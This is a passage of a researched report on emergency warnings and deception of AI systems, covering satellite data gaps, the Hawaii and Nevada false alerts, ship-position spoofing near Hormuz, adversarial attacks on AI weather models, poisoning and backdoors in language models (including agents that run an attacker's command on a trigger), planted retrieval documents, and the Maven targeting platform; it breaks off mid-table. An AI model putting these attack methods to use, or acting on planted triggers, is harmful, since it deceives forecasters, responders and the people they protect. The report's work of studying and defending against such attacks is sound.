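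Scientific American reports a similar proportion, three of the six satellites that supplied such data for US forecasting. If six satellites each crossed a storm twice a day at even intervals, forecasters would have a scan every two hours. With three, they would have one every four. The real gaps are longer and less regular because satellites often pass too far to one side of the storm. Scientific American illustrates why the gaps matter with Hurricane Otis, which grew from a tropical storm to the highest category within a day in October 2023 before hitting Acapulco. A microwave image showed the storm's centre, and signs that it was strengthening, more clearly than an infrared one. Some other satellites have microwave instruments, but PBS's *Why forecasters are concerned about losing 3 key satellites* describes the view from one of the main alternatives as more washed out and less useful for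 locating a storm or judging its strength.

NOAA (2025) played down the loss, calling DMSP "a single dataset in a robust suite" of forecasting tools. This doesn't contradict the forecasters' estimate, because they were counting microwave scans and NOAA was describing all the data its models take in. The loss would affect forecasts less for a hurricane that aircraft are already measuring than for one far out at sea at night.

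The Navy postponed the cutoff to 31 July, then cancelled it two days before that deadline. According to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025), the Navy said that government partners had objected and that it had found a way to modernise without stopping the data. The data would continue until the sensors failed or the programme ended in September 2026. Axios' *NOAA will maintain vital satellite data used for hurricane forecasting* (2025) quotes NOAA promising "no interruption".

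The data still had gaps. NSIDC, the US centre that keeps records of snow and sea ice, traced them to late spring 2025, when the Defense Department gave the processing a lower priority, and warned that they might continue. NOAA's *DMSP F-17 SSMI/S Outage* (2026) describes a break of more than four days in one satellite's data in March 2026, with further outages on the other two. In June, after the next hurricane season had begun, the data stopped twice more, first for 32 hours (NOAA, *SSMI/S data*, 2026) and then for just over four days (NOAA, *DMSP SSMI/S data*, 2026). Together these outages took up 46 per cent of the time between 11 and 23 June.

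The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Space Force to operate the satellites for as long as possible. In August 2026 the Space Force expected them to last until at least 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF to Operate Legacy Weather Sats Until at Least 2028*. They date from 2003, 2006 and 2009, and each was designed to work for five years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's Newest Weather Satellite Feeding Data to NOAA Forecasters* reports that one replacement is in orbit and already supplies NOAA. A second should launch in early 2027. As of October 2026, the permanent cutoff is no longer a threat, but the data could still be interrupted, because the older satellites are past their design life and the June outages happened when data processing stopped on the ground.

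The data in this case were missing without any tampering, though an adversary could also tamper with the data that AI weather models use. Forecasters knew what was missing because NOAA told them, but a model that fills the gap with its own earlier forecast may display a storm with the same apparent certainty as before.

### Hawaii: 38 minutes to correct a false alert

Public alerts leave even less time to notice a bad input. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. The Federal Communications Commission (2018), which regulates US telecommunications, traced the alert to an exercise at the state's emergency management agency.

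A night-shift supervisor had decided to test the incoming day shift without notice. He phoned the warning officers, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but the middle wrongly included the sentence "This is not a drill" from the script for a real attack. The day-shift supervisor had thought the drill was for the night shift, so he was not there to oversee his staff. One officer said he heard only that sentence and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The software showed the same confirmation prompt it used for a test, and he clicked yes. It did not require a second person to approve the alert.

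Within about three minutes, the head of Hawaii's National Guard had confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no missile. The public correction took much longer, for several reasons:

- The agency had no plan for a false alert and no prepared message to correct one.
- At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but told people who had already received it nothing.
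- Calls from the public jammed the agency's telephone lines, which made it harder to spread the news.
- Staff posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but many people did not see it. The governor repeated it four minutes later and afterwards admitted that he had not known his Twitter login.
- Managers discussed which type of message to send and consulted FEMA, although they did not need its permission. Someone then had to write the correction and enter it in the software.

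The correction reached phones at 8:45. State officials had told residents that a missile from North Korea would arrive within about 20 minutes of launch, so people waited well past the time they expected to die. Jones and Silver (2020) studied Twitter posts by people in Hawaii and found that the anxiety they expressed kept rising until the correction came. For some users it remained higher afterwards.

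In November 1979, NORAD officers also saw test data presented as a real attack, but they checked it against the sensors before anyone did anything irreversible. The officer in Hawaii could alert more than a million people without that check. The agency afterwards required two people to approve each alert or test and prepared a correction that staff could send immediately.

### December 2025: an earthquake that did not happen

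A warning that has to go out within seconds can't wait for two people to approve it. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects the first, weaker waves from an earthquake and warns people further away before the strong shaking arrives. On 4 December 2025 it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that did not happen. Fang (2025) reports in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that the alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away.

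USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software misread data from five seismometers as one earthquake. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The system has checks against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

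Five stations appeared to agree, but only three separate things had gone wrong. Suppose each station has a one in a thousand chance of a false reading during some short period. If all the faults are independent, the chance of five at once is

(1/1,000)⁵ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000

If one fault, also with a one in a thousand chance, corrupts three stations together, the chance is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000

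The shared fault makes the false agreement a million times more likely. The real probabilities are unknown, but a rule that counts stations without checking which communication lines they share will be less safe than it appears, for the same reason. The false readings must also resemble an earthquake in timing and strength, so such a coincidence is rarer than calculated here.

More checking would delay alerts. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck further east of Carson City in December 2024, ShakeAlert sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with the correct magnitude and a location about 5 km out. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 km a second, so by then it had spread about 57 km. With ten more seconds of checking, it would have spread about 92 km before the first message. But the shaking would take about 90 seconds to reach San Francisco, so people there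 would still have had more than a minute's warning. It might make sense, then, to alert the nearest towns immediately and hold the message to distant cities until more stations have reported.

Accounts differ on how long the correction took. Fang says that USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* gives roughly an hour. The two may refer to different steps, such as removing the event from the website and publicly announcing that it was false. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress acknowledged that USGS had removed the alert quickly, but asked for its criteria for sending alerts.

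### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed event

A simple rule describes the choice behind all these alerts. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the harm that a warning would prevent if the danger is real. Issuing the warning is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

For an earthquake alert, F is small because most people only have to get under a table. If failing to warn does 999 times as much harm as a false alert, the system should send an alert even when the chance of an earthquake is just above 0.1 per cent, and nearly all its alerts at that level would be false. If an evacuation would prevent only four times as much harm as it causes, officials should wait until the probability passes 20 per cent. These ratios are invented, and much of the argument over real alerts is about what the ratios should be.

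Evacuation can do serious harm. The Japanese parliamentary commission counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March 2011 among patients evacuated from hospitals and nursing homes around the Fukushima plant. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to the health of Fukushima residents that it can directly attribute to radiation exposure. The evacuation may still have been right, because it lowered people's exposure and nobody knew how much worse the accident would become. But officials can't assume that a larger evacuation zone is safer.

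False alarms can also make the next warning less effective. The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. The places may differ in ways the comparison missed, but the result is a reason for F to include lost trust.

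An agency that fears false alarms too much can fail to warn people of real events. When fire destroyed the town of Lahaina in Hawaii in August 2023, killing 102 people, officials on Maui did not sound the outdoor sirens. The head of the county's emergency agency said that residents associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have fled uphill towards the flames. Power and mobile networks were failing, so many people did not receive the alerts sent to their phones. The agency head's concern was reasonable, but the county had no other way to reach everyone, so it should have taught residents beforehand what the sirens could mean.

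Agencies can reduce F without improving their sensors by correcting false alarms quickly. If Hawaii had sent its correction at 8:10, when the National Guard already knew there was no missile, the false alarm would have lasted three minutes instead of 38. A lower F also lowers the probability at which a warning becomes worthwhile, so an agency that can correct itself quickly can justify warning earlier.

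## Deliberate deception of AI models and their sensors, from 2012

The false alerts in Hawaii and Nevada were unintentional, but an adversary who wants to cause a false alert or suppress a true one can study the checks in advance and choose data that passes them. Machine-learning models make this easier in one respect, because they learn their rules from examples and nobody can read those rules to see which inputs would mislead them.

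Two papers did much to start research on deceiving AI models. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov tampered with the examples from which a program learned to tell handwritten digits apart. One well-chosen false example raised its error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered the pictures shown to a network that was already trained. Changes too small for a person to see made it misidentify photographs it had previously got right, and many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks.

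Tampering with a model's training examples is called data poisoning, and a picture altered to fool a trained model is called an adversarial input. Emergency networks also face spoofing, in which an adversary sends false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. Now that agencies use language models, an adversary can also plant false documents in the sources a model searches.

### False ship positions in the Persian Gulf

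A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. If a signal seems to arrive a millionth of a second late, its satellite appears 300 m too far away, because radio waves travel 300 m in that time. The genuine signals are very faint when they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them in stronger radio noise, which can leave the receiver without a position. A spoofer transmits imitations with the wrong timing, so the receiver calculates a false position without any sign of a fault.

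Large ships broadcast their position, name, speed and heading through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. Tracking companies collect these broadcasts and put them on a map. Nothing in an AIS message proves who sent it, so the map can be wrong in two ways. A real ship may broadcast a false position because something has disturbed its receiver, or someone may broadcast the position of a ship that does not exist.

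Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at the maritime intelligence company Windward, saw false clusters of ships near the Strait of Hormuz during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, according to Ta Nea's *Παρεμβολές GPS* (2026). The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates during that war. The UAE blamed a navigational misjudgment, and it is unclear how much GPS interference contributed.

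The interference was much worse in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Within days it had affected at least 1,000 civilian ships, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. Bockmann counted 35 separate clusters, many of them on land. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes a different pattern that appeared on 10 March, when ships off the UAE seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. These tracks were harder to recognise as false than a circle of tankers in the desert, because they looked like normal traffic. The tracking platform MarineTraffic identified them partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings. A large ship normally takes its heading from a compass, which satellite interference does not affect.

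It is often unclear whether false ship positions on a map are meant to mislead the people watching it. In May about 120 ships appeared inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots without changing position. An analyst quoted in Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* thought that the UAE and its neighbours had probably switched on electronic defences after Iranian attacks, and that these had unintentionally affected shipping. No state had admitted responsibility for the interference when Jacobs described it in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*.

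The clearest case of an invented ship came in November. A supertanker called Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker", appeared on some tracking platforms on Sunday the 22nd. By Monday it seemed to have sailed past the US naval blockade, which no Iranian tanker had done since July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains why analysts thought the ship was very likely fake. It had no earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for its working life, and several other tracking services did not show it. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), which relays other outlets' reports, adds that satellite images showed no ship making the journey.

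Analysts suspected that Tehran was sending a message, though nobody has established who sent the signal. The signal was also a crude fake. Before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil sometimes took the identities of demolished ships, gCaptain notes. Such an identity has a valid number and a long history of voyages, so it would have passed two of the checks that exposed the Khat Shekan.

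### Small changes to the data behind a forecast

A spoofed position is usually wrong by a large amount, but an adversarial input can work even when every altered value is nearly correct, because many small changes can push a model's output in the same direction.

Suppose a model adds up 10,000 inputs, giving each a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every input by 0.1. If the changes are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel out. If each change has the same sign as the weight on its input, they all add up:

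typical effect of random changes = √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1

effect of chosen changes = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

The chosen changes are no larger than the random ones, but they have a hundred times the effect. Real models are more complicated than a sum, though many behave roughly like one when the changes are small. So a model that handles ordinary sensor noise well may still be easy to deceive.

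*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares random and deliberate changes to the starting data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. Random noise hardly moved its average forecast. The researchers then calculated changes to steer a 24-hour temperature forecast towards a pattern taken from 120 hours ahead, and the forecast ended up closer to that false target than to the real weather. Changes confined to the temperature data, or to South America, also distorted the forecast.

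*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tested a stronger model, Google's GenCast, on a larger scale. GenCast takes two successive snapshots of the world's weather on a grid and predicts the next one, 12 hours later, then repeats the process. The researchers picked 100 cities at random from the 1,000 largest population centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the data from two days before that time so that GenCast would predict extreme wind, heat or rain in the city.

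A study of the AI weather model GenCast tested what an attacker who controlled one of about a hundred weather satellites could do. It therefore limited the attacker to changes that raised the noise in the data by at most 0.25 per cent of its usual uncertainty. On average, an increase of about 0.08 per cent was enough to make GenCast predict extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25 per cent, the attack added 111 km/h to the predicted wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to twelve hours of rain.

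The method could also hide a real disaster. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three historical events. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, the rain disappeared from the target region and the storm plausibly weakened at sea. Hurricane Katrina's predicted track moved away from New Orleans. The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave lowered temperatures too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would probably have questioned.

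They then tested whether a statistical check could detect the added noise, assuming that the defender knew the natural noise exactly, which no real weather service does. The check would have caught about 3 per cent of the wind and heat attacks and 0.2 per cent of the rain attacks. Two older attack methods needed much larger changes, and the same check caught them in more than 95 per cent of cases, except for one method's attacks on temperature.

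A real attack would face several obstacles. Imgrund and colleagues had GenCast's internal parameters, which Google has published. Without them, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error, and 1,000 trials on a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days. The attacker would also have to keep altering the data as each new forecast replaced the last.

Weather services first combine raw observations into a grid, a step called data assimilation. The largest gap in the study is that the researchers altered the finished grid rather than the observations. The paper compares the changes to tampering with less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but the experiment made tiny changes across the whole grid and did not show that false readings from one satellite would survive assimilation in the form the attack needs. The researchers reply that their limits on the noise were conservative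 and that future AI systems will probably take in raw observations directly, which would remove this obstacle.

### Poisoned training data

Training adjusts a model to reproduce its examples, with no separate check on whether they are true. An attacker who can add examples may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and some unwanted behaviour. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the link. Tests without the trigger show nothing unusual.

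*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data to poison a language model. Many researchers had assumed so, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on so much data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish.

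The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about one word in 600,000. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which an operator would notice at once. A model that gave a plausible but wrong evacuation route would be more dangerous, and the main experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take. In a separate test, a backdoor switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

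An emergency agency is more likely to adapt an existing model to its own documents than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues also tested this step, called fine-tuning, on two models. They planted a trigger that made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a more harmful result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to train them further as agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger was a kind of text that the intended victim's own files would contain, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. When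 the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Three small models are too little evidence to assume that the trend continues in the much larger models now in wide use. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability. An agency that tested only a model's performance before buying it would therefore not detect a backdoor of this kind.

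Poisoning has so far worked less well on models that recognise military vehicles. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and labelled the objects in them as military trucks, so that the model would later classify any vehicle with the patch as a military truck. With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. With 40 per cent poisoned, the best result was 52.2 per cent, but the model's score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, which its developers would probably notice. The poisoned models also mistook many vehicles without a patch for trucks, so the wrong labels may have contributed more to the attack's success than the patch did.

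The required 20 to 40 per cent is a much larger share than one word in 600,000, but 40 per cent of this small collection is at most 582 images. That is not far from the few hundred documents that Souly and colleagues used. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but an army with only a few thousand pictures of an enemy vehicle should consider the number of images an attacker could add, as well as their percentage.

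AutoDetect looks for poisoned images by compressing each picture and trying to rebuild it. Because it learned from ordinary photographs, it rebuilds an unusual patch badly. On the military images it scored 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It barely detected patches of 15 by 15 pixels or smaller in pictures of 320 by 320 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues inserted all the patches digitally, so they do not know how the attack or the detector would perform with a patch painted on a real vehicle.

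### Documents planted for a language model to find

Poisoning a model requires training it on false material. Many organisations, however, give an already trained language model a collection of current documents to consult, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a duty officer asks whether a bridge is open, the software finds the documents closest in wording or meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them.

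The search ranks documents by how closely they match the question, not by whether they are true, and the model usually relies on what the search returns. An attacker can therefore write a document that closely matches an expected question and contains the wrong answer. *TRIS* (2026) credits Zou and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The millions of other documents in the collection did not prevent this, because the search passes only a few results to the model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a newer method that plants a single document per question and presents the false claim as an update to what people previously believed.

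That disguise would suit an emergency, when facts change by the hour and a good assistant should prefer the latest report. Planting several documents also exploits the weakness behind circular reporting, since five texts by one author can look like five sources. The attacker still has to guess the question and get the documents into the collection. Getting them in is much easier when the collection includes web pages or public reports than when a few named staff control what is added.

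### Confirmed attacks and laboratory results

Interference with navigation and ship tracking has affected working systems on a large scale, but the evidence for the other forms of deception comes mainly from experiments.

| Deception | What the attacker must control | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False navigation or ship-tracking signals | A transmitter in range, or a way to feed a tracking service | Confirmed on working systems, though often not who did it or why |
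| Small changes to a model's inputs | A data feed, and usually detailed knowledge of the model | Experiments on real weather models with archived data |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the training examples | Experiments on models that the researchers trained or adapted |
| Planted documents | Some of the documents that the model searches | Experiments, and a disputed case involving public chatbots |

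Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of tests. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5 per cent and suggested that the chatbots used those sites mainly when little else was available on a subject.

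Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, list poisoned data, spoofed sensors and hidden triggers among the ways military decision-support systems might fail, and describe these failures as observed in experimental settings. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened, because a military might not recognise an attack, and would have good reasons to keep it secret if it did. Kunertova (2026), in the Atlantic Council study *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that foreign interference in complex AI systems can be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction.

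### What each defence misses

Digital signatures on AIS messages would have made the Khat Shekan harder to invent. They would not have corrected the positions of the ships that appeared inland near Abu Dhabi if the ships' own equipment was broadcasting those positions. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation data to civilian users since 2025, which makes signals harder to forge, but someone can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. Signatures also don't prevent the signer from falsifying data, and Imgrund and colleagues point out that a country operating a weather satellite could itself alter the data.

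Comparing different types of sensor catches many of these cases, because someone who can fake a radio message can't easily fake a ship's hull in a satellite photograph. But a photograph may be hours old, and it doesn't give the ship's name. Several instruments on a ship's bridge may also take their position from the same satellite receiver, so comparing them isn't an independent check. In March 2026 an EU maritime security centre advised crews in the Gulf to rely more on radar and on what they could see, but the same advisory said the disruption had affected radar too, Schuler reports. By November the interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

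Tests of physical plausibility reject a tanker travelling at 50 knots, but they are weak against slow changes. If a false signal adds half a knot to a ship's apparent speed, each new position looks reasonable:

error after six hours = 0.5 knots × 6 hours = 3 nautical miles

The shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz are about two nautical miles wide, so by then the ship could be outside its lane. A forecast can also be plausible but wrong, as the altered forecast of Cyclone Amphan was.

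A weather service could compare an AI forecast with one from a traditional physics-based model. If it did so only when the AI predicted extreme weather, it would never check a forecast from which an attacker had removed a storm. Running both models every time would show that the forecasts disagree, but it would cost more. Forecasters would still have to decide which model to believe, and Imgrund and colleagues note that AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than traditional ones.

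In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published the guidance *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to get data from reliable sources, record its provenance, sign trusted versions and use checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file.

Large image collections often consist of web links, and the picture behind a link can change after someone has approved it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of one such collection, LAION-400M, for about $60. A checksum recorded at the time of approval would reveal that a picture had changed, but it wouldn't detect poison that was already there or show whether a correctly stored sensor reading was true.

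*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes defenses against planted documents, with provenance controls on the collection and filters that examine documents before the model reads them. A filter that looks for suspicious wording can miss a well-written lie. Strict provenance rules are safer, but in a flood they could exclude the first true report of a broken levee, which may come from a resident unknown to anyone in the system. An agency could still show that report to a person and keep it out of the automatic answer until someone confirms it.

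### Whether more sources help or hurt

Many of these defences depend on comparing data from different sources, but people disagree about whether adding sources makes a system safer. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that more data makes an AI system more useful but also more exposed, especially when it mixes military intelligence with commercial and public information. It cites the near-boarding of a Chinese ship as an example of the risks, although that was an error, not an attack. Imgrund and colleagues make a similar point about weather forecasts, which combine data from nearly a hundred satellites belonging to countries with conflicting interests.

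By contrast, Kunertova recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems and maintain and rehearse backup ways of sending information. The proofs about attacked sensors also support adding sources, provided that enough uncompromised ones measure the same thing.

Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how the system combines its sources. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each source, independently of the others.

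| Number of sources | Attacker succeeds if any one source is corrupt | Attacker succeeds only with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

Going from one source to nine makes the first system six times easier to deceive and the second more than a hundred times harder. If all nine sources share a flaw that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of exploiting, the chance of deceiving the second system goes back up to at least 10 per cent.

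The AI systems in this section often resemble the first column more than their designers might expect. When a language model answers from only the five closest documents, the others in the collection have no effect on the answer, and each website added to the collection gives an attacker another place to plant text. GenCast does not use a majority vote among satellites, so one corrupted satellite could be enough to change the forecast if the experiment carries over to real observations.

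A shared network can move towards the second column by requiring separate confirmation before it acts on a surprising claim, and by counting documents with the same origin only once. This takes time and requires provenance information that the network may not have. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using only trusted data where safety is critical, and accept that this may make forecasts less accurate. The hurricane forecasters who nearly lost half their microwave scans in 2025 would be choosing a similar kind of loss if they gave up foreign satellites.

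## Maven, from 2017: one AI platform for many military and intelligence feeds

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version of the Maven Smart System in 2024, and the number has since grown. Whether extra sources make a system safer or easier to deceive is therefore a practical question for the command. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the 2024 figure from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports on one map, where staff also choose targets and assign weapons to them.

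### From drone video to a permanent programme

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrower aim of building software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. The Pentagon wanted it because American drones were recording more footage than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, which displays what the image-recognition models find.

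The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, shaped the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 the platform was central to how the corps chose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software and soldiers tried it in the next exercise. Soldiers once noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and the developers improved it. Such a drop in accuracy is easiest to notice in an exercise, because the organisers know what the software should find and where.

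US forces used Maven during the airlift from Kabul in 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025. In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility for the project between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took the image models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform and managed its text functions. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that an official blamed Congress for holding up this division.

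In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by 30 September, with its own line in the long-term defence budget. He also moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unconfirmed.

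### How a target moves through the platform

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse. An image model, trained on millions of labelled pictures, detects the vehicle and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike. The analyst confirms or corrects the label and can open other data about the same spot, such as a radar image or an intercepted call, without switching programs.

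If the staff decide that the lorry is a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and artillery that could hit it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a strike request then goes up the chain of command. Once a person approves it, the Army's version can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write. Afterwards, staff use drone video to judge the damage and store their assessment in the same system.

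People therefore have two main chances to stop a mistake: when they check the label and when they approve the strike. Both checks mostly cover what the image model has marked. An analyst can reject a yellow box around a bus full of children, but if the model misses a bus parked behind the warehouse, no box draws attention to it. Even a correct box doesn't show who is inside the vehicle.

That limit may have led to two deaths in October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that one of the men inside, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm and his two friends died. Barakat said they were driving home from work at an olive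 press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the people who ordered the attack misidentified the men in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

### What the language models add

The image models detect objects, while the language models work with text and lists of those detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe tools for asking questions about uploaded files and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information.

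A language model can therefore draw false conclusions from an image model's mistakes. If the image model misses most lorries under cloud, a language model that receives only the list of detections may report that the enemy stops moving supplies in bad weather. That is plausible, so an analyst has no obvious reason to reopen the video. To catch the error, the analyst would need to know how often the image model misses vehicles in those conditions, or to see detections from a radar that works through cloud.

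The Pentagon's plans go beyond such assistants to fully machine-generated intelligence products, which were announced for June 2026. It is unclear whether commanders now receive them. No analyst would check such a product before it reached its readers, so readers would need another way to trace each claim to the image or intercept behind it.

### Linking the services and allies

Maven is now central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a larger plan that the Pentagon has pursued in various versions since 2019. The plan is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Space Force, and with allied forces, so that any suitable unit could act on what any other unit has detected. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

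The plan is incomplete. CSIS reports that in April 2025 the congressional auditor GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had set no concrete goals for measuring it. GAO also criticised restrictive data rules and duplicated effort between the services.

Much of the missing data concerns the military's own forces. Their positions appear on shared maps, but details of ammunition, aircraft repairs and crew training are often kept in a single unit's spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of software that assigns two available pilots to a mission with a particular missile. Unless someone has entered the pilots' qualifications, the software can't check whether they are allowed to use the missile, so somebody has to phone the squadron.

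Secrecy limits what users can see, even on a complete network. The platform restricts data by each user's role and clearance, which allowed NATO members to join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. A separate tool helps staff apply the rules on releasing intelligence to foreign governments. Staff can search those rules with a language model, and the tool can send releasable material to partner networks automatically. This could get warnings to allies sooner, but if the tool misapplies a rule, it may expose a source or withhold something an ally needs.

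Users with different clearances can also see different evidence for the same place on the map. For example, an American officer may see a warehouse and an intercepted call about families sheltering inside it, while an allied officer sees only the warehouse. If the ally then agrees that the warehouse is a valid target, the agreement adds little, because the ally hasn't seen the call. A marker showing that the system has withheld something would help, though sometimes the marker itself would reveal a secret.

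### What the speed and size figures measure

Officials and researchers have published several figures for Maven's performance. They measure different things, and none is a rate of correct decisions.

| Claim | Source and basis |
|---|---|
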